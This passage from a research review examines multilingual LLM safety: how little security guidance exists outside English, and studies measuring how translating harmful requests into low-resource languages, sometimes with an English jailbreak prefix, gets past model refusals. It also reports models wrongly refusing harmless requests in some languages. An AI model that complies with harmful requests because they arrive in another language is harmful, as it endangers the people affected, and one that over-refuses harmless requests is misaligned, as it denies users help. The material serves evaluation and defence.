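| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2025 edition | English, November 2024 | At least ten, including Korean (June 2025) and Japanese (July 2025) |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2026 edition | English, August 2026 | None listed by 5 December 2026 |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | English, December 2025 | None listed by 2 December 2026 |
| OWASP governance checklist, version 1.1 | English, April 2024 | Japanese (same day); French for version 1.0 only |
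| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | English, January 2023 | Japanese (by August 2024), Arabic (by January 2025) |
| NIST Playbook | English, March 2023 | None listed |
| NIST Generative AI Profile | English, July 2024 | None listed |
| AI Guidelines for Business (Japan) | Japanese, April 2024 | English |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (TC260, China) | Chinese, September 2024 | English (same time) |
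| International AI Safety Report | English, January 2025 | Reportedly Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish |

English has the most guidance, and other governments translate their own work into it. But Japanese, Chinese, German and French all have original guidance, and several more languages have at least OWASP's 2025 list. Every language in the table belongs to a large economy or a large group of states. The gap between English and the other languages in the table is therefore smaller than the gap between some fifteen well-resourced languages and the thousands of others, whose speakers mostly have to read such documents in a second language.

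### Do the documents mention testing in other languages?

The prompt injection entry in OWASP's 2025 edition mentions language as a possible weakness. In the last of its nine example attacks, titled "Multilingual/Obfuscated Attack", an attacker uses several languages to evade filters or manipulate the model.

The same entry then recommends seven countermeasures, and none of them mentions language:

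| Countermeasure | Does it depend on the user's language? |
|---|---|
| Restrict the model's role in its instructions | Yes, the model has to apply them in every language |
| Define the format of outputs and check it with ordinary code | Hardly |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Yes, heavily |
| Give the model only the access it needs | No |
| Require human approval for risky actions | Only in that the approver must be able to read the request |
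| Separate and label untrusted content | Partly, since the model has to heed the labels |
| Run adversarial tests | Yes, a test in one language may miss faults in another |

The second column assesses how the measures work, using distinctions that OWASP does not make. This assessment suggests that much of the list would help the Tanzanian team even if its model refused less reliably in Swahili. For example, an assistant that has no access to patient records cannot reveal them, whatever the wording or language of the request.

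The omission does the most damage in filtering and testing. OWASP recommends filtering with rules for sensitive categories, checks for forbidden strings, and semantic filters, which look at meaning. A list of English strings will not match a Swahili sentence, and a semantic filter's accuracy is limited by how well it handles the language. OWASP also calls for regular penetration tests and simulated breaches that treat the model as an untrusted user, but a team could run these regularly in English alone and believe it had complied.

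The entry on supply chains is a little more helpful. It tells readers who choose another company's model to red-team it thoroughly, especially for their intended uses. A careful reader in Dar es Salaam would take "uses" to include the users' language. But a reader who hasn't yet thought of language as a security matter needs the hint most and could easily miss it.

NIST's Generative AI Profile discusses language under harmful bias and acknowledges that a model may perform less well outside English or in some dialects. This warning concerns quality and fairness, so readers would have to infer that refusals might weaken too. They would also need to know English to read the warning.

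The easiest way to fix this fault is to change the English originals. OWASP could have added a sentence to its seventh countermeasure telling readers to repeat their tests in every language their users write in. All eleven translations would then have included it with almost no extra work.

### What translation can repair, and what it costs

Translation addresses one specific problem, that people who deploy AI can't comfortably read the advice. It costs little when volunteers do the work. The Korean edition of OWASP's list has 37 numbered pages and credits three translators. A professional could translate that much in a few weeks, so the seven-month delay mostly reflects spare-time work, reviews and waiting between steps. A modest grant to pay reviewers would probably shorten the delay more than a call for more translators.

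Demand is harder to estimate. OWASP (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of the new English edition in its first 48 hours. The counter on another page showed 101 for OWASP's German translation of the earlier edition. These figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different editions and lengths of time, and readers can get the files elsewhere. They are consistent with the possibility that many German security engineers read the English version. If so, additional volunteer time would do more good if spent on translations for engineers who can't read English.

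Vocabulary causes trouble even for careful human translators. The Korean team spelled some English terms in Korean letters, such as "prompt injection", and translated others literally, such as "jailbreak". For "excessive agency" they chose a word that means delegation and put the English in brackets after it. These choices are sensible, but they show that there are no settled Korean terms yet. Elsewhere, the text uses three different Korean words for the "training" of a model, one of which normally means the education of people. It also translates the name of DecodingTrust, a published test of model trustworthiness, as an ordinary phrase meaning roughly "decoding reliability", so a Korean engineer who wanted to run the test would have trouble finding it.

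The Arabic version of NIST's framework, *AI RMF 1.0*, has a similar problem with the function called "map". It uses a word that can mean charting but more commonly means planning. A reader could think this is the stage where an organization plans its response to risks, when NIST means the stage where it identifies them. Translators could prevent many such problems by agreeing on a shared glossary and reusing it for each edition.

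Official translations may seem less necessary now that language models translate so well. Anyone can paste the 2026 edition into a chatbot and read it in Korean today, probably months before the volunteers finish. For the Korean 2025 edition, OWASP chose to use only human translators, citing the technical and critical nature of the text. That choice is harder to defend now than it was then. The human version has the faults described above, several of which a current model given a glossary would probably have avoided.

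Official translations still have some advantages. If every reader makes a private machine translation, the same risk may have a different name in each office, and a company can't cite a private translation in a contract or an audit. A Japanese engineer who introduced the framework in Classmethod's 2026 article *I tried to understand NIST AI RMF (AI Risk Management Framework)* still pointed readers to the official Japanese translation alongside the English original. A reader who knows no English also can't tell when a machine has reversed an instruction. This danger is greatest in the languages that machines translate worst, such as Hausa in the policy documents mentioned earlier.

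A mixed method looks better than either extreme. The publisher would release a machine translation on the same day as the English, label it as a draft, and have local security engineers review it, starting with the terms and the recommended countermeasures. If this had replaced all the work before the Korean draft PDF of April 2025, and the later stages had taken as long as they did, the final version would have appeared after 69 days instead of 204, with a usable draft available from the first day. The gain could be even larger for Swahili, where machine translation is good and no volunteers have finished an edition. Languages that machines translate badly would still need paid human translators.

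It is uncertain how much any of this would strengthen defenses. Japanese has more guidance than almost any language except English, yet in the joint government tests described earlier, safeguards against jailbreaking were about as weak in Japanese as in Swahili. But those tests measured models whose developers can read English, so the result doesn't show that guidance is useless. Translated guidance mainly reaches the people who deploy models, and the tests did not cover the precautions they take themselves.

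## Translated harmful requests: from GPT-4 in 2023 to 79 languages in 2026

A model's refusals have to work in the user's language, whatever guidance the deployer has read, and researchers have tested this directly since 2023. In one of the best-known tests, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public English test set, into twelve languages. They sent every version to GPT-4 and translated its answers back into English. They told OpenAI about the results before publishing them.

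Annotators gave each answer one of three labels. "Bypass" meant that GPT-4 engaged with the request and stayed on topic, and "reject" meant that it recognized the harm and refused. "Unclear" covered nonsense and answers that neither helped nor refused. The languages fell into three groups of four, according to how much data each had:

| Group | Bypass rate in single languages | Average bypass rate | Average unclear rate | Combined bypass rate |
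|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | 16% to 53% | 35% | 43% | 79% |
| Mid-resource | 2% to 13% | 8% | 3% | 22% |
| High-resource | 1% to 7% | 3% | 1% | 11% |
| English | 1% | – | 0% | – |

The 79% in the last column, the figure people usually quote, is a combined rate. It counts a request as successful if GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer in at least one of the group's four languages, so it describes an attacker who tries one language after another. The rate in each single language was lower.

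### How four languages add up to 79%

The combined rate can never be lower than the rate in the worst single language, which was 53%. It would have stayed at 53% if GPT-4 had answered the same requests in every language. If success in one language had told us nothing about success in another, the combined rate would have been:

combined rate = 1 − (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × (1 − *p*₃) × (1 − *p*₄)

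Each *p* is the bypass rate in one language. For the four low-resource languages, the formula gives 84%, fairly close to the observed 79%. So GPT-4 mostly failed on different requests in different languages, and each extra language gave the attacker another chance to bypass its safeguards.

Comparing the low-resource group's combined rate of 79% with 1% for English is a little unfair, because English had one attempt at each request and the low-resource group had four. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, likewise warns that trying several ready-made wrappers around a request uncovers more failures without making any single attempt more effective. Comparing the language groups with each other is fairer, since each had four languages, and the low-resource group still did far worse. For someone who speaks only one low-resource language, the average of 35%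 is a better guide than the combined rate.

Yong and colleagues counted an answer as a bypass if it engaged with the request, whether or not its instructions would have worked. Many of the unclear answers repeated phrases until they became meaningless, explained a sensitive word without giving any instructions, or translated the request into English. The researchers also compared translation with an English role-play text then popular online, which got on-topic answers to 56% of the requests in a single attempt. The role-play answers were more detailed than those in low-resource languages. So in 2023, translation got past GPT-4's safeguards about as well as the most popular English method, and probably gave an attacker less useful results.

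### Accidental and deliberate exposure

In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Deng, Zhang and colleagues tested accidental exposure to harmful answers separately from deliberate attacks. Most of them worked at Alibaba's research laboratory.

In a pilot, they machine-translated 15 harmful prompts into 30 languages and sent them to ChatGPT. About 11% of responses were unsafe in high-resource languages, compared with 55% in low-resource ones. For the main test they added 300 requests, each the first sentence of a red-teaming conversation that Anthropic had published. Native speakers translated all 315 requests into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a sample, aiming for a pass rate above 97%. Later researchers criticized the resulting test set, MultiJail, for overlooking local culture.

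Deng and colleagues sent the translated requests unaltered in what they call the unintentional scenario. In the intentional scenario, they put an English jailbreak text before each request. They translated the answers into English with Google Translate, then used GPT-4 to grade them as safe, unsafe or invalid.

| Unsafe response rate | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Request alone, English | 0.6% | 1.0% |
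| Request alone, high-resource languages | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Request alone, medium-resource languages | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Request alone, low-resource languages | 14.9% | 10.2% |
| With jailbreak text, English | 72.1% | 28.3% |
| With jailbreak text, nine other languages | 80.9% | 40.7% |

Speakers of the low-resource languages were thus about three times as likely as speakers of the high-resource ones to get a harmful answer to the same request. The jailbreak text mattered much more than the language. With it, translation added 9 points for ChatGPT and 12 for GPT-4, and how much data a language had made little further difference. Deng and colleagues suggest that the jailbreak text dominated the model's decision. They also report a rate of 79.05% for GPT-4 when an attacker tries all nine languages with the jailbreak text, which is close to the other 79% only by coincidence.

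The name "unintentional" doesn't fit the first scenario well, because the requests came from people who were trying to make a model misbehave. The parent with the open medicine bottle would ask something quite different. The 10% for GPT-4 is evidence that refusals were weaker in these languages, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users who speak them received harmful advice.

The trend for ChatGPT also depends heavily on one language. The low-resource group was Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, and ChatGPT's rate in Bengali was 28.3%. Without Bengali, the group's average drops to 8.3%, which is below the medium-resource average. GPT-4's low-resource average without Bengali is still above its medium-resource average, at 8.9% against 4.1%. Yong and colleagues had classed Bengali as mid-resource, so the two papers define "low-resource" differently.

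Both papers tested the same version of GPT-4, so their results can be compared directly. They found unsafe or on-topic answers to 0.96% and 0.95% of requests in English, and to 13.3% and 12.7% in Bengali. These results nearly agree even though the papers used different requests, translators and graders. Most of the gap between the headline figures of 79% and 10% therefore comes from which languages each team chose and whether it combined them.

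### Ten models in 79 languages

A handful of languages can't show how far the problem extends. In October 2026 Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, reported a test of ten widely deployed models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Its main measure is the conditional bypass rate, the share of requests handled safely in English that the model answers unsafely after translation:

conditional bypass rate = safe in English but unsafe after translation ÷ safe in English

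Suppose testers send 1,000 harmful requests. The model answers 200 of them unsafely in English and 400 unsafely after translation, including 160 that it also answered unsafely in English.

| | Unsafe after translation | Safe after translation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in English | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Safe in English | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The conditional bypass rate is 240 ÷ 800, or 30%. The plain unsafe response rate rises from 20% to 40%, but the 40% overstates the effect of translation because it includes 160 failures that an English speaker could have produced anyway. The conditional rate excludes those failures. Across the ten models, mean conditional rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

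The conditional bypass rate also has a weakness, because it counts only answers that go from safe to unsafe. The 40 requests in the example that became safe after translation don't affect it. Suppose instead that the model answers 200 of 1,000 requests unsafely in English and 200 unsafely after translation, but only 100 are the same requests. The model is no less safe overall after translation, yet the conditional bypass rate is 100 ÷ 800, or 12.5%. Some answers would also change if the requests were just reworded in English. Calculating the same rate for English paraphrases would help show how much of a 22% or 44% rate comes from language.

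Failures concentrate in some language families, and the models broadly share this pattern, but Migone cautions that it is confounded with translation quality. If the software translates a family badly, a model may fail to recognize a harmful request because the sentence is garbled, and a grader may then misread a garbled answer. The languages that look least protected may partly be the ones the software translates worst. Differences between models in how the families rank by failure rate are more trustworthy, since they held up under all the controls. That makes sense if every model received the same translations, because a bad translation alone can't explain why one model handles it and another doesn't.

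Rankings also call for caution, because nine of the ten models changed places when Migone applied three versions of the conditioning to the same answers. Suppose model A handles 900 of 1,000 requests safely in English and fails on 270 of them (30%) after translation. Model B handles only 600 safely and fails on 150 of them (25%). B has the lower failure rate, but its 600 may be mostly the easy requests. If all 600 are also among A's 900, and A fails on just 120 of them, then A's rate on the shared requests is 20%, while B's is still 25%. A difference of this kind is not a good reason for a buyer to choose one model over another.

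### The company behind the study

Fernando Migone is vice president of research and innovation at Welo Data, a company with an interest in the result, according to a company press document (Welo Data, 2026). Welo Data is an AI training-data business owned by Welocalize, according to a press release (Welo Data, 2025). It has published its own report, *Global Security Blind Spots*, which has the same main title as the paper and covers the same 79 languages. The paper and the report very probably rest on the same tests.

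Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes the method most fully. The company took requests from five public test sets, including AdvBench and MultiJail, and translated them using commercial machine translation with some human checks. It collected about 210,000 answers, roughly 266 for each model in each language, and marked them with an automated grader. Some prompts were safe or controversial rather than harmful, so a harmful answer did not always follow a harmful request.

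Unsafe response rates rose by up to 25 percentage points outside English. For some models they rose by less than 6 points, but only because their rates were high in every language, including English. The odds of an unsafe answer were 60% to 90% higher in the two worst language families than in low-resource Indo-European languages. If the rate in those Indo-European languages were 25%, the rate in the worst families would be about 35% to 39%. Welo Data connects the difference to how much data each family has, while the later paper is more careful and warns about translation quality.

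On the same page, Welo Data tells companies that deploy AI to demand multilingual audits and offers to evaluate their models. It also runs a leaderboard, *Evals*, with 50 prompts from the same dataset. Because the firm earns money from multilingual testing, it has more reason to look for gaps than for their absence, so independent replication would be useful. This doesn't make the measurements wrong, and a firm trying only to sell rankings would be unlikely to publish a paper showing that rankings from such data are unstable.

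### Smaller gaps in other tests

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from July 2026, gives much less alarming results. It contains harmful requests for 335 kinds of risk mentioned in laws and policies, with two requests for each risk in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded the answers, giving 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance.

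GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 both in English and across all four languages because the providers' filters blocked every request before it reached the models. Such filters could be a good remedy for weak refusals in another language. However, *AIR-BENCH Live* didn't send any harmless requests, so it didn't measure over-blocking.

The scores of the other twelve models fell by 0.03 on average between English and the four-language total. Since that total includes English, it slightly hides the gap. The score outside English is:

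score outside English = (4 × score in all languages − score in English) ÷ 3

This puts the average fall at about 0.04. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell the most, from 0.65 in English to about 0.49 in the other three languages. Three models did slightly better outside English, and a retest of 61 model configurations found this much more often.

Marx and Dunaiski (2026) also found that translating single harmful requests into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu was not enough to bypass the safeguards of the commercial services ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok. In 2023, GPT-4 had answered 53% of such requests in Zulu. The 2026 result is among the best evidence that developers have fixed the original fault, at least in its simplest form, but it is hard to reconcile with the lowest mean rate of 21.9% in the 79-language study.

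A weaker test points the other way. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, sent harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. An open translation model translated the requests, a small guard model graded the answers, and the experiment took about two hours on a consumer computer. The model gave no unsafe answers to the 75 requests in English. In the other five languages, 35 of its 375 answers were unsafe, or 9.3%. Most of these were answers to the 25 requests that included a passage of background text, where the rate was 19%, compared with 4% for the 50 plain requests.

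Gaikwad calculates about a 1 in 770 chance of a difference this large if English and the other languages were equally safe. That calculation treats the 375 answers as independent, but they come from 75 requests sent five times each. As few as ten requests could account for all 35 failures. Zero failures in 75 English answers is also compatible with a true English failure rate of up to about 5%. The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

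Gaikwad also considers the drop from 79% in 2023 to about 9% consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training, but the comparison doesn't support that. The 79% combines four languages, the 9% is an average, and the two tests share only Hindi and Bengali. In those two languages, GPT-4 averaged 9.9% in 2023 and Llama averaged 10.0% in 2026. Because these are different models, the similar averages aren't evidence against progress either.

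### Why the figures disagree

| Test | Models | Languages besides English | Grader | Result outside English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | GPT-4 | 12, of which 4 low-resource | People | 35% on average in low-resource languages |
| Deng and colleagues | ChatGPT, GPT-4 | 9, of which 3 low-resource | GPT-4, reading translations | 15% and 10% in low-resource languages |
| Migone | 10 widely deployed models | 78, all low-resource | Automated, by Welo Data's account | 22% to 44% of requests that were safe in English |
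| *AIR-BENCH Live* | 14 models | 3, none low-resource | GPT-5.4-mini | Average fall of 0.04 in safety score, leaving out two models behind filters |
| Gaikwad | Llama-3.1-8B | 5, from Hindi to Yoruba | Small guard model | 9% on average |

The choice of languages explains much of the contrast between *AIR-BENCH Live* and the 79-language study. Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese are well-resourced, and GPT-4's refusals already held up fairly well in such languages in 2023. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) put parts of harmful requests into Chinese and Spanish and found that GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of them, whatever the mix of languages. The benchmark's small gap is therefore reassuring for people who use well-resourced languages, but it has little bearing on less-resourced ones, such as those spoken in Tanzania.

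Marx and Dunaiski may have found so little difference between languages because of the models they tested. Their choice of languages can't explain it, since it included several low-resource ones. The models were all commercial services, which may run filters like those that produced the perfect scores in *AIR-BENCH Live*. Open models that people run themselves usually come without such filters, and they show large gaps. *How I Aligned Your Model* found that translated requests succeeded 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals against four open models.

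Two open models of similar size can fail in opposite ways outside English. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) sent the same requests to Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B in English and 11 other languages. Llama refused 97.5% of the unsafe requests in English but only 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen refused unsafe requests at nearly the same rate across languages, but it wrongly refused 6.4% of harmless requests in English and 13% to 24% in the other languages, a problem that a test containing only unsafe requests would have missed.

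Grading errors can be as large as the gaps being measured. The harmlessness scores discussed earlier for ChatGPT, PaLM-2, Llama-2 and Vicuna come from *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023), which used ChatGPT to judge every answer in English translation. Human annotators checked 1,400 of its judgments and agreed with 88.5%. An error in roughly one judgment out of nine is tolerable when the unsafe response rate is 37%, as it was for ChatGPT in Bengali, but not when it is around 1%, as in English. Wang and colleagues also examined 100 cases where GPT-4 and ChatGPT disagreed as judges. In 70 of them, GPT-4 had wrongly called a safe answer unsafe, so using it as the judge would have raised the reported unsafe rates.

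Translating answers before grading them, as most of these studies did, can also change the verdict. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) graded 163 Igbo answers with and without translation. The judge's two verdicts on harm matched for 72.4% of the answers, and the share rated harmful was 46.6% with one method and 57.1% with the other. This 10.5-point difference from the grading method alone is larger than the entire gap in Gaikwad's test.

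### Whether anyone could use the answers

An unsafe answer helps an attacker only if its instructions are clear and correct, and none of the headline rates measures that. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that GPT-4 gave relevant answers to about 80% of harmful requests in low-resource languages and nearly all in high-resource ones. A later paper, *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, separately labels answers that are too general to act on, misunderstand the request or are too garbled to follow. What counts as useful help also depends on local infrastructure, regulations and the habits of local attackers, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

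In the 2023 test, GPT-4's poor skills in low-resource languages made its safeguards look stronger than they were. It answered 35% of requests in those languages on topic, refused 21% and was unclear on 43%, so 62% of the responses clear enough to classify were on topic. If GPT-4 had known the languages better and kept the same refusal habits, its bypass rate might have been closer to 62% than to 35%.

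Models can still appear safe in a language because they understand it badly. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) concludes that apparent safety in Yoruba largely came from models failing to engage with the request. In a milder case, Llama reproduced copyrighted song lyrics in English but couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics at all, so Gaikwad dropped the lyrics requests from the results. As models learn a language, their unsafe response rate in it can rise without any change in their safety training, so a low rate in one version may not hold in the next.

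The Tanzanian health service could try a remedy that costs almost nothing. Wang and colleagues instructed ChatGPT to think in English before answering in the user's language, and this cut its unsafe answers outside English by 42%. The instruction helps when the model has learned to refuse a request in English but fails to refuse it in other languages. It can't help much if the model misreads the request. The result is three years old and Swahili was not among the ten languages tested, so the staff would have to check it on their own model.

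Gaikwad's two-hour probe would be a reasonable way to do that, with a few changes. The team could send each request in several English wordings as well as in Swahili, to see how much the answers vary without translation, and include harmless medical questions to catch over-blocking. Gaikwad acknowledges that no Yoruba speaker read the six answers behind one of the highest rates. In Dar es Salaam, a nurse who speaks Swahili could easily read a few dozen flagged answers in an afternoon and judge whether any would hurt someone.

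## A retest of 61 model configurations: some were weakest in English

Zhang, Patel, Truong and Koyejo (2026) tested whether safeguards work best in English, as most studies of translated requests assume. They ran MultiJail, the 315 harmful requests that native speakers translated for Deng and colleagues in 2023, on 61 configurations of newer commercial models. English was the least safe of ten languages for 22 of the configurations.

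Zhang and colleagues ran 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek at up to four settings each, which differ in how much randomness goes into the choice of words. Each combination of model and setting is a configuration, and there were 61. They sent each configuration the 315 requests in all ten languages (3,150 prompts) ten times, which produced about 1.9 million answers. The model judge, GPT-5.2, scored the answers from 1 (step-by-step harmful help) to 5 (a clear refusal), and the researchers then reduced the scores to safe or unsafe.

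### Why a raw rate is hard to interpret

Suppose a model answers 15% of harmful requests in Swahili. It may be lax in every language, or it may have had little safety training in Swahili. Swahili may be difficult for all models, or a few of the requests may have changed meaning in translation. The unsafe response rate combines all these causes in one number.

It also counts every request equally, although some are barely harmful. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate how harmful the 315 English requests looked, and it rated 45 as mostly harmless or open to a harmless reading. One is a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card details. A model gets the same credit for refusing to answer this as for refusing to help with a weapon.

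To separate the causes, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. A student who gets 70% on a hard exam may know more than one who gets 80% on an easy exam, so examiners estimate the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together, from the whole pattern of right and wrong answers. Here the configurations are the students, the requests are the questions, and a safe answer counts as correct. The probability of a safe answer is:

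P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. The other symbols are:

| Symbol | Meaning | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| θ | General tendency to answer safely | Configuration |
| δ | How much safer the configuration is in this language than θ alone would suggest | Configuration and language |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English | Request |
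| γ | How much harder the language makes requests in general | Language |
| τ | Extra difficulty of this particular request in this language | Request and language |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer configurations from less safe ones | Request |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there.

If α = 1, θ = 1, δ = 0 and β = −1, the value in square brackets for English is 1 − (−1) = 2, and P is about 0.88. In a language where γ = 0.3 and τ = 0.7, the value falls to 1 and P falls to about 0.73, so the chance of an unsafe answer rises from 12% to 27%.

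The effect of the same one-point shift depends on the request. If β = 1, the probability P of a safe answer falls from 50% to 27%. If β = −4, as for a request that almost every model refuses, P falls only from 99.3% to 98.2%. A test of blatant requests will therefore show a smaller language gap than a test of borderline requests, even with the same models and languages.

A model can also be safer outside English if δ is large enough. With δ = 1.5 in the example, P in the second language rises to 0.92, above the English figure.

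### How anchor prompts separate γ and τ

The formula contains γ and τ only as a sum. Adding 0.1 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 0.1 from every Swahili τ would leave the predictions unchanged. The answers alone therefore cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from the language and how much from particular requests.

Zhang and colleagues solved this by holding τ close to zero for 40 anchor prompts, requests whose relative difficulty changed least between languages. If the anchors are typically 0.3 harder in Swahili than in English, γ is 0.3. Another request that is 1.0 harder in Swahili then has a τ of 0.7.

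This only works if the anchors are stable. A standard selection method found no request that behaved the same way in all ten languages, so the researchers devised their own method and tested it on simulated data. When half the simulated requests had language-specific difficulty in a realistic pattern, 27% of the anchors it chose were unsuitable, compared with about 50% for a random choice. When all the shifts in difficulty went in the same direction, 60% were unsuitable, which is worse than random. Individual values of γ and τ are therefore approximate, but the result for English doesn't depend on them because it also appears in the raw rates.

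### Which models were weakest in English

| Family | Models | Configurations | Weakest in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (xAI) | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| Gemini (Google) | 6 | 24 | 0 |

GPT models were often weakest in Swahili or Javanese, as the earlier studies would predict. The Frontier Model Forum has cited the paper as evidence that safeguards degrade outside English, but that pattern fits the GPT models better than the Grok models.

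If each of the ten languages were equally likely to come last, English would do so for about six of the 61 configurations. It came last for 22, far more than that, but those results are not independent. Changing the settings hardly affected θ, so the four versions of a model are nearly one model counted four times. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with one configuration per model, English came last for 6 of 16. The results also cluster by company, so the evidence comes from two whole model families and part of a third.

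Grok is the clearest example. Its configurations gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of requests in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. Most of the difference came from the versions that answer without first writing out their reasoning. Their rate was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali, compared with 10.0% and 6.8% for the reasoning versions.

Grok's Bengali rate is close to the 12.7% that Deng and colleagues found for GPT-4 in 2023 on the same requests, but GPT-4's English rate was under 1%. The comparison is rough because the judges differed, but it suggests that Grok is unusual more for its weak refusals in English than for strong refusals in other languages. Grok still gave unsafe answers to about one in seven harmful requests in Swahili.

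The DeepSeek result is less certain because the model's unsafe rate was only about 2.8%, or roughly nine unsafe answers per language in each run, so a handful of requests could decide which language scores worst. The result is consistent with an earlier test in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025), which found that DeepSeek's models were more prone to harmful answers in English than in Chinese.

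The conditional bypass rate used in the 79-language study could not have shown any of this, because it doesn't count answers that become safe after translation.

### Did the models understand the requests?

Grok might have seemed safer outside English only because it understood the requests poorly. To test this, Zhang and colleagues used another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to check about 200,000 Grok answers for signs that Grok had not understood the language, such as translation requests or off-topic replies.

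It found such signs in 2.2% of answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali combined, with the highest share in Javanese, at 4.0%. Excluding these answers, along with invalid ones and those the provider had blocked, raised the unsafe rate in Javanese from 15.4% to 16.1%, still well below the 22.3% in English.

This rules out plain incomprehension as the main cause of Grok's result. It is weaker evidence against partial understanding, because the check counted any refusal, and any attempt to engage with the content, as a genuine response. A model would pass if it refused after recognizing one alarming word, or if it understood the request but wrote too poorly to give usable instructions. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a test in Indian languages, warns that weak text generation may account for some of the apparent safety in low-resource languages. Zhang and colleagues audited only Grok, so the check provides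 little evidence about the two Claude configurations or DeepSeek.

### Could the judge be stricter in English?

GPT-5.2 may recognize harm more readily in English than in Bengali. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how a judge's errors can create a difference between two systems that are equally safe. The same reasoning applies to two languages:

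measured rate = (share of unsafe answers caught × true rate) + (share of safe answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

If Grok's true unsafe rate in Bengali were also 22%, and the judge never flagged a safe answer, the judge would have had to miss about 44% of the unsafe answers to report 12.3%.

Two human evaluators checked 300 of the judge's verdicts, 30 per language, and agreed with 93% and 97% of them. Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) averaged 0.96 in English, 1.00 in Swahili and 0.73 in Bengali. Thirty answers are too few to rule out a serious bias in the judge's Bengali verdicts. The full agreement in Swahili is more reassuring, and Grok's rate in Swahili was also well below its English rate.

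Zhang and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judges. For one Grok configuration, using Gemini lowered the overall unsafe rate from 28.1% to 27.0%, and using Claude raised it from 28.8% to 32.7%. These changes are small relative to the rates. For DeepSeek, the rate went from 2.8% to 2.0% with Gemini and 3.6% with Claude. Changes of that size might reorder ten languages with rates near 3%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend publishing a judge's error rates separately for each system. A multilingual test should also publish them for each language, using far more than 30 answers.

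### Translation and culture

Poor translation explains little of the extra difficulty of particular requests. Its correlation with τ was about −0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the variance. But bad translations produced some of the most extreme values of τ. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translated requests and found problems in 11%, including 40 that were poor or unintelligible, even though Deng and colleagues had originally checked the translations.

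One request about car theft accounts for seven of the fifteen largest values of τ. Its Bengali version asks about warming up a car, yet the judge marked more than half of the answers unsafe. A developer who relied on that τ might spend money on safety training to fix an error in the test.

The native speakers also examined 30 well-translated requests with extreme values and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some mentioned American institutions, such as Social Security numbers, and some sounded less threatening in translation.

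Zhang and colleagues suggest using high values of τ to find requests that need a new translation or more safety training. This is a sensible way to repair a test set, as long as a native speaker reads each request before anyone decides which remedy it needs.

### The same pattern on other requests

Zhang and colleagues also ran 53 configurations on XSafety, the test set Wang and colleagues published in 2023, to see whether the result was specific to MultiJail. English was again the weakest language for 22 configurations. All four models that Wang and colleagues originally tested on XSafety had been safest in English.

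This replication is stronger than Zhang and colleagues suggest, because most of XSafety's English requests are translations. Wang and colleagues took 13 of its 14 categories from a Chinese collection. Zhang and colleagues describe both test sets as written in English, and if they were, harmful requests might work best in English only because that was their original wording.

XSafety also reduces the risk that developers trained their models on the public requests used to test them. Wang and colleagues avoided red-teaming data from OpenAI and Anthropic for this reason, while MultiJail consists entirely of requests those two companies had published. Training on the English originals would probably make models safer in English, though, so it is unlikely to have caused the reversal.

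Independent tests of open models give mixed results. *How I Aligned Your Model* compared English requests with versions in up to 60 languages, using a different judge and two other sources of requests, HarmBench and WildGuardMix:

| Unsafe response rate | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuardMix, English | WildGuardMix, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
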